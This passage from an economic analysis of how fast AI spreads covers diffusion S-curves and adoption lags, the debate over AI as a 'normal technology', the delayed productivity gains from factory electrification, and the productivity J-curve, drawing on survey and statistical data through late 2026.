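| 5 | 28% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 24% | 24% | 75% |

How long chips last also affects whether AI earns enough to cover its costs. Halving their assumed life doubles the yearly charge for them. If that charge was more than 43% of a data centre's yearly cost before doubling, Warren and Gildea's coverage figure would drop from 143% to below 100%.

Kshirsagar's conclusion that a crash would leave little for newcomers to buy seems too pessimistic. A three-year-old chip can still run the models it ran when new, and its owner will keep it running as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Advisor Perspectives reported in November 2025 that rents for Nvidia chips launched in 2020 and 2022 had slumped as shortages eased, which is bad for their owners but gives users cheap capacity. A crash would also slow the arrival of better chips,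 so the old ones would stay competitive for longer. The buildings and grid connections would last for decades, and trained models don't wear out. Kshirsagar himself suggests that openly available models could be the useful leftovers of an AI bust.

He also worries that the owners of AI infrastructure can keep more of the gains than railways could, because they see how customers use their models and sell products that compete with those customers' own. Keeping more of the gains could prevent a bust by making the investment profitable, but it would spread the benefits less widely. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that AI prices fell a thousandfold, which suggests that competition has so far stopped the owners from doing this.

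### When a crash would delay an AI transition

A crash would delay AI most if it came while further progress still depended on much larger data centres, because developers would have to postpone their biggest training runs and capability would improve more slowly. The delay would be worse if losses on data-centre debt spread to banks and other lenders, because businesses in every industry would then struggle to borrow for the changes that AI requires. It would also be worse if the slump lasted longer than the useful life of the chips. A railway could still be used if customers took ten years to arrive, but after five or six years without new equipment, an AI campus might have little of value left except its building and power supply.

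A crash would matter much less if AI could already do most of the work that businesses wanted from it. Existing data centres would keep running under new owners, probably at lower prices, and adoption might even speed up. Investment wouldn't have to stop either. The five big companies' spending in 2025 was still within their operating cash flow, so they could continue at roughly that year's rate even without outside lenders, as long as their other businesses held up.

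A crash would therefore probably delay the transition by years rather than decades, unless it led to a long depression or to political hostility like that faced by nuclear power. A delay of a few years would barely lengthen a surge that lasts half a century, but it could double the length of a transition that would otherwise take three or four years.

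## How technologies spread from a few sectors to all

An AI transition could take three or four years only if people and businesses adopted AI much faster than they adopted most earlier technologies. Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion, and they have measured it for technologies ranging from hybrid corn to mobile networks. This evidence is better than that for long waves, but it is easy to misread because one study may count the countries that have a technology, another the firms that own it, and a third the hours people spend using it.

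### The S-curve

The American economist Zvi Griliches set the pattern for this research in 1957 with a study of how Midwestern farmers switched to hybrid corn. The share of land under hybrid seed rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer farmers were left to switch. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), give the logistic curve that economists usually fit to such data. In its simplest form it is

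*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *s* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year *t*, *t*₀ is the year when half of them have, and *k* sets the speed.

The formula implies that the ratio of adopters to holdouts, *s*/(1 − *s*), grows at the constant rate *k*. Between 10% and 90% adoption, this ratio rises 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. Since ln 81 is about 4.4, the rise takes about 4.4/*k* years, which is about nine years if *k* is 0.5 and 29 years if *k* is 0.15. The earlier climb from 1% to 10% takes about 2.4/*k* years, or 16 years at the slower pace, and most people would hardly notice the technology during that time.

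Economists have two main explanations for the S-shape. In "epidemic" models, people adopt a technology after learning about it from others, so adoption is fastest when many people have adopted it and many others still haven't. In "rank" models, firms differ in how much they would gain, and more of them adopt the technology as it gets cheaper or better. AI has already become so much cheaper that price is probably not what stops most of the remaining firms from using it. They may not know what to use it for, or they may face other costs, such as paying staff to check its work.

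### Counting users and counting use

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. They found that diffusion no longer follows a logistic curve once the measure includes how much adopters use a technology. A logistic curve levels off at a ceiling. The share of homes with electricity has a ceiling of 100%, but the amount of electricity each home uses can keep growing for decades after the last home is connected.

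Suppose the share of firms using a technology rises from 10% to 90% in nine years, while each firm that has it doubles its use every three years. By the end, nine times as many firms use it and each uses it eight times as much, so total use has risen 72-fold. From then on, the number of adopters barely grows, but total use still doubles every three years. Anyone who counted only adopters would think diffusion was almost over.

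A steep S-curve of adoption can also lead people to overestimate economic change. If most adopters use a technology only once a month, the economy may barely change.

Economists partly avoid this problem by comparing levels of use across countries. Fink and colleagues describe a "usage lag", which is the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Vietnam, for example, did not reach the 1980 American level of personal computer use until 1994, a usage lag of 14 years.

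### How long technologies take to arrive

The most cited figures in this field measure the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, rather than its spread across sectors. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated the lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years, with a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

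Both teams infer the date of arrival from the way use grows afterwards. Leaving out some terms, the equation is

log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

where *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Five years after arrival it adds 0.2*c* a year, but after fifty years it adds only 0.02*c*. If growth in use is still slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. A country whose curve has the same shape but lies lower, with a smaller *a*, got the technology at the same time and uses it less.

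The table gives some of Fink and colleagues' estimates. The last column shows how intensively developing economies use each technology once they have it, compared with advanced economies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use in developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years | 62% |
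| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Lags have clearly fallen, but probably by less than the newest figures suggest. The only technologies from after 1990 in Fink and colleagues' data are three generations of mobile network, and each could reuse masts and customers from the one before. The data also count the people living within range of these networks, not the people using them. Because the data end in 2023, a technology from 2009 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years, whereas estimated lags for ships are as long as 180 years. The 15-year average for technologies from after 2000 is also hard to reconcile with the individual estimates, since the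 only two such technologies in the data, 3G and 4G, have lags of 7 and 2 years.

The measured lag also depends on the chosen starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives a lag of 37 years. Counting from the first mass-market models would give a much shorter lag.

These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it takes to transform the economy. The United States had electricity almost as soon as anyone did, so its adoption lag was close to zero, but the share of American households with electricity took around four decades to rise from zero to 70%. The 119-year lag for ships, by contrast, overstates how long they took to have a large economic effect. It is an average over 38 countries, many of them latecomers, and steamships had changed world trade long before the last of these countries had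 any.

A technology can arrive in a country without transforming its economy. Many countries had the same machines as the West, sometimes within a few years, but got much less out of them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) find that over two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags converged with those of rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of average income in the West to average income in the rest of the world grew by a factor of 3.9. In their model, differences in diffusion account for about three quarters of that increase, and differences in intensity of use drove the divergence in the twentieth century.

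By this measure, AI's adoption lag is a matter of months in many countries, since anyone with an internet connection and access to ChatGPT could try it soon after its launch. That may be a record, but it is little help in predicting how long AI will take to change those countries' economies.

### AI against earlier technologies

Data on adoption within one country are more useful for comparison. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits a trend to the adoption of household technologies in the United States, from electricity to microwave ovens. The time a technology took to reach 70% of homes fell from about 40 years around 1900 to about 17 years around 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives eight years to reach 10% of homes and thirteen to reach 70%. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later.

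The trend includes only technologies that eventually reached 70% of homes, which leaves out the slowest and least successful. Comparing ChatGPT with this trend also means comparing a service that anyone could try for free with appliances that households had to buy. Counting from the 2020 release of GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, would add only two years, so the choice of launch date does not explain the gap.

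Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) make the most careful comparison of adoption speeds in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They ran nationally representative surveys in the United States and measured each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. People took up generative AI at work faster than they had the personal computer. When home use is included, it spread faster than both the PC and the internet, and by a wider margin. In late 2024, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but only 10% of workers used it every workday, and workers used it for between 1% and 7% of all work hours.

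More recent surveys show the same contrast between how many people use AI and how often they use it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of American adults used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users did so every week, but only a quarter did so every day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) gives third-quarter figures for use at work, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports the Census Bureau's figures for businesses.

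| Who uses AI in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 62% |
| Adults who use it every day | About 15% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Employees who use it at work every day | 16% |
| Businesses that use AI | 25% |
| Computing and publishing businesses that use AI | Over 60% |

The share of businesses using AI is lower than the share of employees using it, for at least two reasons. A count of businesses gives a bakery with three staff the same weight as a bank, and employees can use AI at work even if their employer has not adopted it. Surveys of workers also disagree about the trend. Gallup, like Bick and colleagues, finds use at work still rising towards 50%, but a series by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows a fall.

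The S-curve gives a rough idea of the pace. If everyone eventually uses generative AI, the rise from 45% in late 2024 to 62% in May 2026 implies a *k* of about 0.46. Adoption would then take nine or ten years to go from 10% to 90%, reaching 90% around the start of 2030. If only 80% of adults will ever want it, the same figures imply a *k* of 0.66, and adoption would reach 90% of that ceiling by the end of 2027. Two surveys of slightly different age groups aren't enough to distinguish these cases. Either way, adoption takes years rather than decades, but adoption here means using AI at all.

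Projections for businesses have fared worse. In 2025 Epoch AI used payments data from Ramp, a corporate credit card company, to estimate that almost 40% of American businesses were paying for AI. A simple S-curve projected about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI warned that Ramp's customers tend to adopt early, and the Census figure of a quarter in late 2026 suggests the warning was justified.

Businesses expect AI adoption to grow little over the next three years. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises the results. On net, only 4% of firms expect to start using AI within three years. If adoption grew as fast as it does among individuals, a group at 50% would rise by about 30 percentage points in that time. Firms in most of the countries expect to use less generative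 AI, but more robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing.

These forecasts are surprising, given how many people are still taking up generative AI. Some executives may be disappointed with it, while others may expect it to become part of ordinary software and no longer think of it as a separate tool. It is also unclear how well executives can predict a technology that changes every few months. But their answers suggest that businesses are not rushing to reorganise around AI, since executives would presumably know if their own firms planned to.

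### The argument that people set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this gap between trying AI and relying on it will take decades to close. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet and expect its effects to be just as large. They expect the change to be slow because, in their view, a new technology has to pass through four stages, each with its own speed limit.

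A new technology goes through four stages. The first is invention, such as a new kind of language model. Innovation turns the invention into products, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use them, and diffusion is the wider change in working practices, organisations, laws and norms that lets people use them well. Better models speed up invention directly but do much less for the later stages, where people and institutions set the pace. Narayanan makes this point about adoption in slides for a World Bank conference, writing that it "happens at human speed".

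Safety is one of the main limits on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation that might arise. A sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Self-driving cars needed two decades of cautious road trials, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, discusses two reasons such trials are slow: developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and few people want to be test subjects.

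Institutions may be even slower to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks. Making better technology available would not fix this by itself.

The guide also criticizes the statistics behind claims of rapid adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is usually compared with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends have joined, and with services that began as invitation-only or required a subscription. Two months is also too short for users to change how they work. They prefer to look at what people do with AI. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used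 them on a given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Some of this evidence is out of date. The guide says that ChatGPT's growth soon slowed, taking a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. But the slowdown did not last. By Epoch AI's figures, ChatGPT went from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025. The example of the thinking models arguably supports the other side. The guide itself reports that their use rose sharply once OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides automatically when to think at length. Millions of people started using a more capable system without learning anything new or changing their habits. So at least some barriers to diffusion are faults in the product, which a developer can remove quickly.

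The dispute is partly about what "diffusion" means. Economists who count adopters can fairly say that generative AI has diffused faster than the PC. Narayanan and Kapoor reserve the word for the point when people have rearranged their work around a technology, and by that definition AI's diffusion has barely begun. They also argue that AI feels faster than it is because each new capability reaches everyone on the day of its release, and everyone has to decide at once whether to use it. Early internet users got used to the technology gradually, as prices fell and websites appeared.

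### Fast adopters and slow ones

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis detector, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

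These figures probably include very light use. A rise from 19% to 79% in one year implies that use among lawyers would go from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half, six times as fast as among American adults in general. The 76% for doctors is also far above the American Medical Association's 12%, so the two surveys almost certainly measured different things. Still, people do adopt AI without waiting for permission, which they could not do with a railway or a power station.

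People who bypass an institution can adopt a tool quickly, but the institution stays much as it was. For example, a doctor can check a treatment plan with a chatbot, but can't use one to change how many nurses a ward has or who is liable for a mistake.

AI Futures Project's second argument does not depend on most people adopting AI. In its scenario, the adopters that matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models, so the usual obstacles hardly apply to them. The reply also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, because a politician's aide could settle a tariff policy with AI in a single session. This is a good argument about power and about how fast AI itself might improve. It is weaker on total output, most of which comes from shops, hospitals, farms, building sites and other places that have no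 part in the scenario.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the dispute from the newsletter Second Thoughts, suggests two other reasons why history could be a poor guide. A sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies required people to redesign the job. Firms that adopt AI quickly might also take customers from those that don't, as Uber did with taxi companies. This kind of competition is ordinary creative destruction, so it will be slow wherever it is hard for new firms to enter. A new hospital, for example, needs licences, insurers and a building.

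AI's slow effects so far are weak evidence that its later effects will be slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that electricity was also slow to raise productivity but still proved transformative. People who expect rapid diffusion mostly base their prediction on what more capable systems would do, so today's surveys do not test it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

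Narayanan has since made his claim more conditional. In a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. In 2025 he and Kapoor had stressed that their argument would hold even then, because the obstacles lie outside the AI, though they admitted in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. Both sides could be right about diffusion for different periods, since human learning and institutions could set the pace until AI systems can do most of the adapting.

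### One sector at a time, or all at once

AI has partly departed from the pattern that Schumpeter and Perez describe, in which a technology spreads outward from a few industries. Since 62% of adults use generative AI and more than half of employees use AI at work at least occasionally, AI must already have some users in almost every industry, four years after ChatGPT's launch. It reached this many kinds of workplace sooner than any earlier general-purpose technology, mainly because most workers already had the computer or phone they needed to use it.

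AI use still differs between sectors. Computing and publishing businesses are more than twice as likely as the average business to use AI. Bick and colleagues find that potential productivity gains vary widely between industries, and that a firm's own policies and attitudes affect how much its workers use AI. Programming is probably furthest ahead. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI for coding, and a 2025 statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. Nothing in the surveys suggests that nursing, farming or construction is close to these levels.

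One can estimate how many years one sector is behind another, as with the usage lag between countries, by assuming that every sector follows the same S-curve and some started earlier. If AI spreads among businesses as fast as among individuals, with *k* at 0.46, the average business is a little over three years behind computing and publishing and will reach their current level of use in early 2030. If *k* is 0.15, it is ten years behind and will reach that level around the end of 2036.

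The thin layer of use could shorten these gaps, because people who already use AI at home or for odd jobs at work don't need to hear about it, buy equipment or learn the basics before their employer adopts it. It does less to deepen that use. A business counts as an AI user in the Census figures whether it uses AI for most of its paperwork or only to draft an occasional advertisement, so even at the faster date, a typical business would have AI but could still be doing most of its work the old way.

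## Why productivity gains come after adoption

American factories adopted electricity well before their productivity growth sped up. By 1919 electric motors supplied over half of the power that drove their machines, yet output per hour had grown more slowly since 1899 than in the previous twenty years, when steam was dominant. Productivity began to grow rapidly only in the 1920s. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why companies' heavy spending on computers had not produced a visible rise in productivity. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

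### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceilings. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took a third to three quarters of the engine's power, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

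Factories probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms.

In the 1890s some factories changed to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops, so managers could stop one group without stopping the rest. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs.

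Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, had much larger benefits. Factories could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. Removing the shafts made room for overhead cranes and better lighting. At an engineering meeting in 1901, a professor reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Engineers at such meetings were probably enthusiasts, but factory owners also cared more about output than fuel. The superintendent of one locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

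A few factories used unit drive before 1900, but it became the most common method only after the First World War. The table combines Devine's figures with data on purchased electricity from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of driving power | Share of motor power running on purchased electricity | Output per hour (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
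|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 37% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years when electricity went from almost nothing to half of the power used to drive machinery. It rose by another 72% in the next ten years. A forecast based on the productivity figures of 1919 would therefore have badly underestimated electricity's effect.

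### Why it took forty years

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same break in the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

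David and Wright blame the delay mainly on old factories that still worked. Owners of sound buildings full of shafts and belts had little reason to scrap them, so many added motors to the equipment they already had. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after 1914–17. Machines also had to be adapted for unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies could build new factories around unit drive.

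Evidence from individual factories supports much of this account. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses reports from North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not, and extra capital and energy explain only a small part of the gain in output per worker. Water-powered mills switched more slowly than steam-powered ones, probably because their owners had more money invested in the old system. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or individual owners, who may have found it harder to raise money. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to switch, but only within about 30 kilometres.

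Damron's records show whether a factory used electricity but not how, so Damron cannot separate the effect of new motors from that of a new layout. Electricity was also not the only cause of the surge. Damron cites estimates that it accounts for between a quarter and a half of TFP growth in manufacturing from 1919 to 1929. TFP grew by 5% a year in that period, so even a quarter of that growth exceeds the entire annual rate of the preceding decades. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade. David and Wright think this pushed employers to hire more carefully and organise work better. Ford's assembly methods were spreading at the same time.

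Some of the forty years therefore came from obstacles that AI mostly does not face, such as the wait for a power network and the cost of writing off line shafts. The large gains came from changing how people worked, which took longer than installing motors, and this is the part of the history most likely to apply to AI.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business costs money before it brings returns, and official statistics leave out much of what the money buys. Statisticians record an investment when a firm buys a computer, but mostly record only wages when its staff spend a year redesigning how they handle orders. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this omission makes productivity look too low in the early years of a general-purpose technology and too high later.

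Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. They then return to their jobs, and the new methods add $500,000 a year to output.

| Year | Goods produced | Unmeasured reorganisation | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
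| 1 and 2 | $9 million | $1 million a year | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 onwards | $10.5 million | None | $105,000 | $105,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises by almost 17% in the third year, which leaves output per worker 5% higher than before the fall. Even this 5% is not a gain in TFP if the new methods are treated as an asset that cost $2 million and now yields $500,000 a year. The firm does not make up for its lost production until the end of year six, so a survey in year three could include a sensible project that had not yet paid for itself.

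For the economy as a whole, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in measured TFP growth. For one type of investment, it is

true growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ)

Here *m* is the value a firm creates for each dollar of measured investment, including the unmeasured work that goes with it, and *s* is measured investment as a share of output. The growth rates of investment and of the capital stock are *g*ᵢ and *g*ₖ. If *m* is 5 and *s* is 1%, official figures understate growth by 0.8 percentage points a year when investment grows by 40% a year and the stock by 20%. If *s* later rises to 2%, while investment growth slows to 5% and stock growth to 15%, the figures overstate growth by the same amount. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

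To estimate *m*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare companies' stock-market values with the assets on their books. They cite an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $12 of market value. Using this method, they calculate that true TFP was 15.9% higher than the official measure by the end of 2017, largely because of software. They judged that AI's effect was small at that time but growing.

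The method probably overstates the hidden investment in some companies, because a high share price can also reflect market power or a bubble. The J-curve is also too easy to invoke, because a technology that will never raise productivity and one that will do so in five years can both show no gain today. Researchers can tell them apart by surveying firms about whether they are spending heavily on reorganisation.

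### Light bulb or dynamo

The size of the eventual gain matters as well as the delay. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues distinguish inventions that raise growth only while they spread from those that keep raising it. In the title of an earlier version, they asked whether generative AI was a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. Once every workshop had electric light, the bulb could add little more to growth. The dynamo, which generates electricity, stands for general-purpose technologies, and the microscope stands for tools that make research more productive.

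If AI eventually lets every business produce 5% more and takes ten years to spread, it adds about half a percentage point a year to growth for those ten years and then stops adding to it. If AI is instead like the dynamo, it would keep adding to growth as better versions and new uses brought further gains that also had to spread.

Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. It has already led to further products, such as software agents that write code or handle medical paperwork. The hardware also keeps improving, with the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips falling by about 24% a year between 2007 and 2024. But Baily and colleagues point out that computing had advanced enormously by the end of the 1940s, and the surge in productivity came some fifty years later. They also warn that the effects of earlier information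 technology may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to contribute a good deal just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

### What the figures show so far

In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, they answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so they had not yet seen what the models of 2026 could do.

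American executives in another survey were more positive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* reports gains in labour productivity, with the largest in finance and highly skilled services. Both results can be right. If one firm in ten gained 10% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 1%.

The later version of that survey, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), helps show where firms are on the J-curve. It covered 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread, but at most firms it was shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions. Baslandze and colleagues also found a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies, which they attributed to revenue arriving late. But unlike in earlier waves, the typical firm had added little capital per worker. Firms that buy subscriptions and change little else have hardly started on the J-curve.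 They have not reached its dip and have no large hidden investment that is about to pay off.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. But profit is an imperfect guide to productivity. If every accounting firm uses AI to halve the time an audit takes, competition may force them to pass the saving to clients, leaving their profits unchanged.

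National statistics show no surge either. American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.2% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau's November release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, gives 2.1% for the year to the third quarter. Both rates are close to the average for the current business cycle, which began before ChatGPT was released.

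These figures are too noisy to rule out a modest effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently revised that average from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. The gain of half a percentage point a year that executives expect could take several years to stand out. A sudden transition in output would be easy to see, and it had not begun by the autumn of 2026.

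### Can AI do the reorganising?

All these delays depend on people doing the reorganising. With electricity, people had to redesign the factories because motors could not do it. A sufficiently capable AI agent could study how a business works, rewrite its software, train its staff and correct its own mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, describes AI's potential to solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job as the main reason some forecasters expect it to depart from the historical pattern.

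This would change the J-curve a great deal. Suppose agents help the ten workers in the example finish the redesign in two months instead of two years. The firm loses about $170,000 of production, then gains about $420,000 over the rest of the year. Its output for the first year is 2.5% higher, so annual figures show no dip.

A firm might not need to reorganise if an agent could take over a whole job, as a new employee does. Putting an electric motor where a factory's steam engine had been achieved very little, but the possible saving was small because driving machinery made up less than a tenth of production costs. Labour is a much larger share of costs in most services. If wages are 60% of a firm's costs, and agents do a third of the work for a tenth of the price, total costs fall by 18% without any redesign.

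New firms are another way to avoid slow reorganisation. In the early twentieth century, electric utilities had more success selling power to companies that were building new factories than to those that already generated their own. Baily and colleagues expect businesses that were digital from the start to lead in generative AI, since they have less to change. A company built around AI could have agents do most of the work from its first day.

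How soon such firms could replace the old ones depends on how fast they can grow. If they begin with 1% of an industry's sales and double their share every year, they will have more than half of the market in about six years. If their share grows by 25% a year, it will take about eighteen. Hiring and training normally limit a company's growth, but these firms can add agents by paying for more computing. Their main limits might then be finding customers and any part of the business that needs buildings or licences.

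The more cautious forecast in *The pause before the gale*, a newsletter post, is that productivity will rise mainly in a growing minority of firms willing to rethink how they organise work. Industries where customers can easily switch to those firms could still change rapidly.

### What agents cannot easily speed up

The RAND review lists regulation, liability, organisational change and infrastructure among the reasons to expect AI to spread slowly, however capable it becomes. More capable agents would weaken some of these obstacles much more than others.

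Data access is partly a technical problem. Baily and colleagues note that earlier AI systems needed teams with access to data from across the company, which meant breaking down barriers between departments. Agents can make sense of messy records far faster than a consultant, but a hospital still has to decide whether to let agents read patient files, and a bank whether to let them move money. New firms don't have these internal barriers but often lack the data, because their established rivals own it.

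Trust depends on evidence, and impressions are poor evidence. The RAND review cites a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is little guide to how today's agents perform. The misjudgement is more worrying, because it means managers have to measure whether AI helps. They can do this quickly when mistakes appear soon. If an agent handles 10,000 insurance claims in a week, an auditor can sample them the week after. But if an agent designs a bridge, some faults may not appear for ten years, and a more capable agent does not shorten that wait.

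When an AI agent gives bad medical advice or files a false tax return, someone has to pay for the damage. Many firms will keep a person in charge of each decision until they know who is liable. AI companies could speed up adoption by accepting the liability for a fee, and insurers could do the same once they had enough claims to estimate the risk. Both are likely to do this first in work where errors cost little and are easy to notice.

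Buildings and equipment are the obstacle most like those that delayed the gains from electricity. Agents could plan a better warehouse in an afternoon, but builders would still need months to convert it, and the owner might sensibly wait until the old equipment wore out. Such delays would affect factories, farms and hospitals far more than law firms or software companies. They would also limit how much total output could rise from speeding up office work, because production depends on its slowest essential tasks.

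The RAND review treats the speed of diffusion as one of three central disagreements in forecasting, along with how soon AI will reach human level and how fast it will improve after that. A forecaster can expect human-level AI within a few years and still put economic transformation in the 2040s or later. In a 2023 survey that the review cites, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Much of that 69-year gap probably comes from how the survey worded its questions, so it mainly shows how unsettled expert opinion is and is hard to take literally as a forecast of deployment.

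The review suggests that forecasters may keep disagreeing about diffusion until they see how well more capable systems overcome these barriers. Software and publishing should provide an early test because they have little physical plant and already use AI more than most industries. If capable agents can reorganise a business in months, output per hour in these two industries should rise sharply well before it does in manufacturing or health care. If it does not, slow construction and old machinery cannot explain the delay.

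## Bottleneck tasks and the size of the gains

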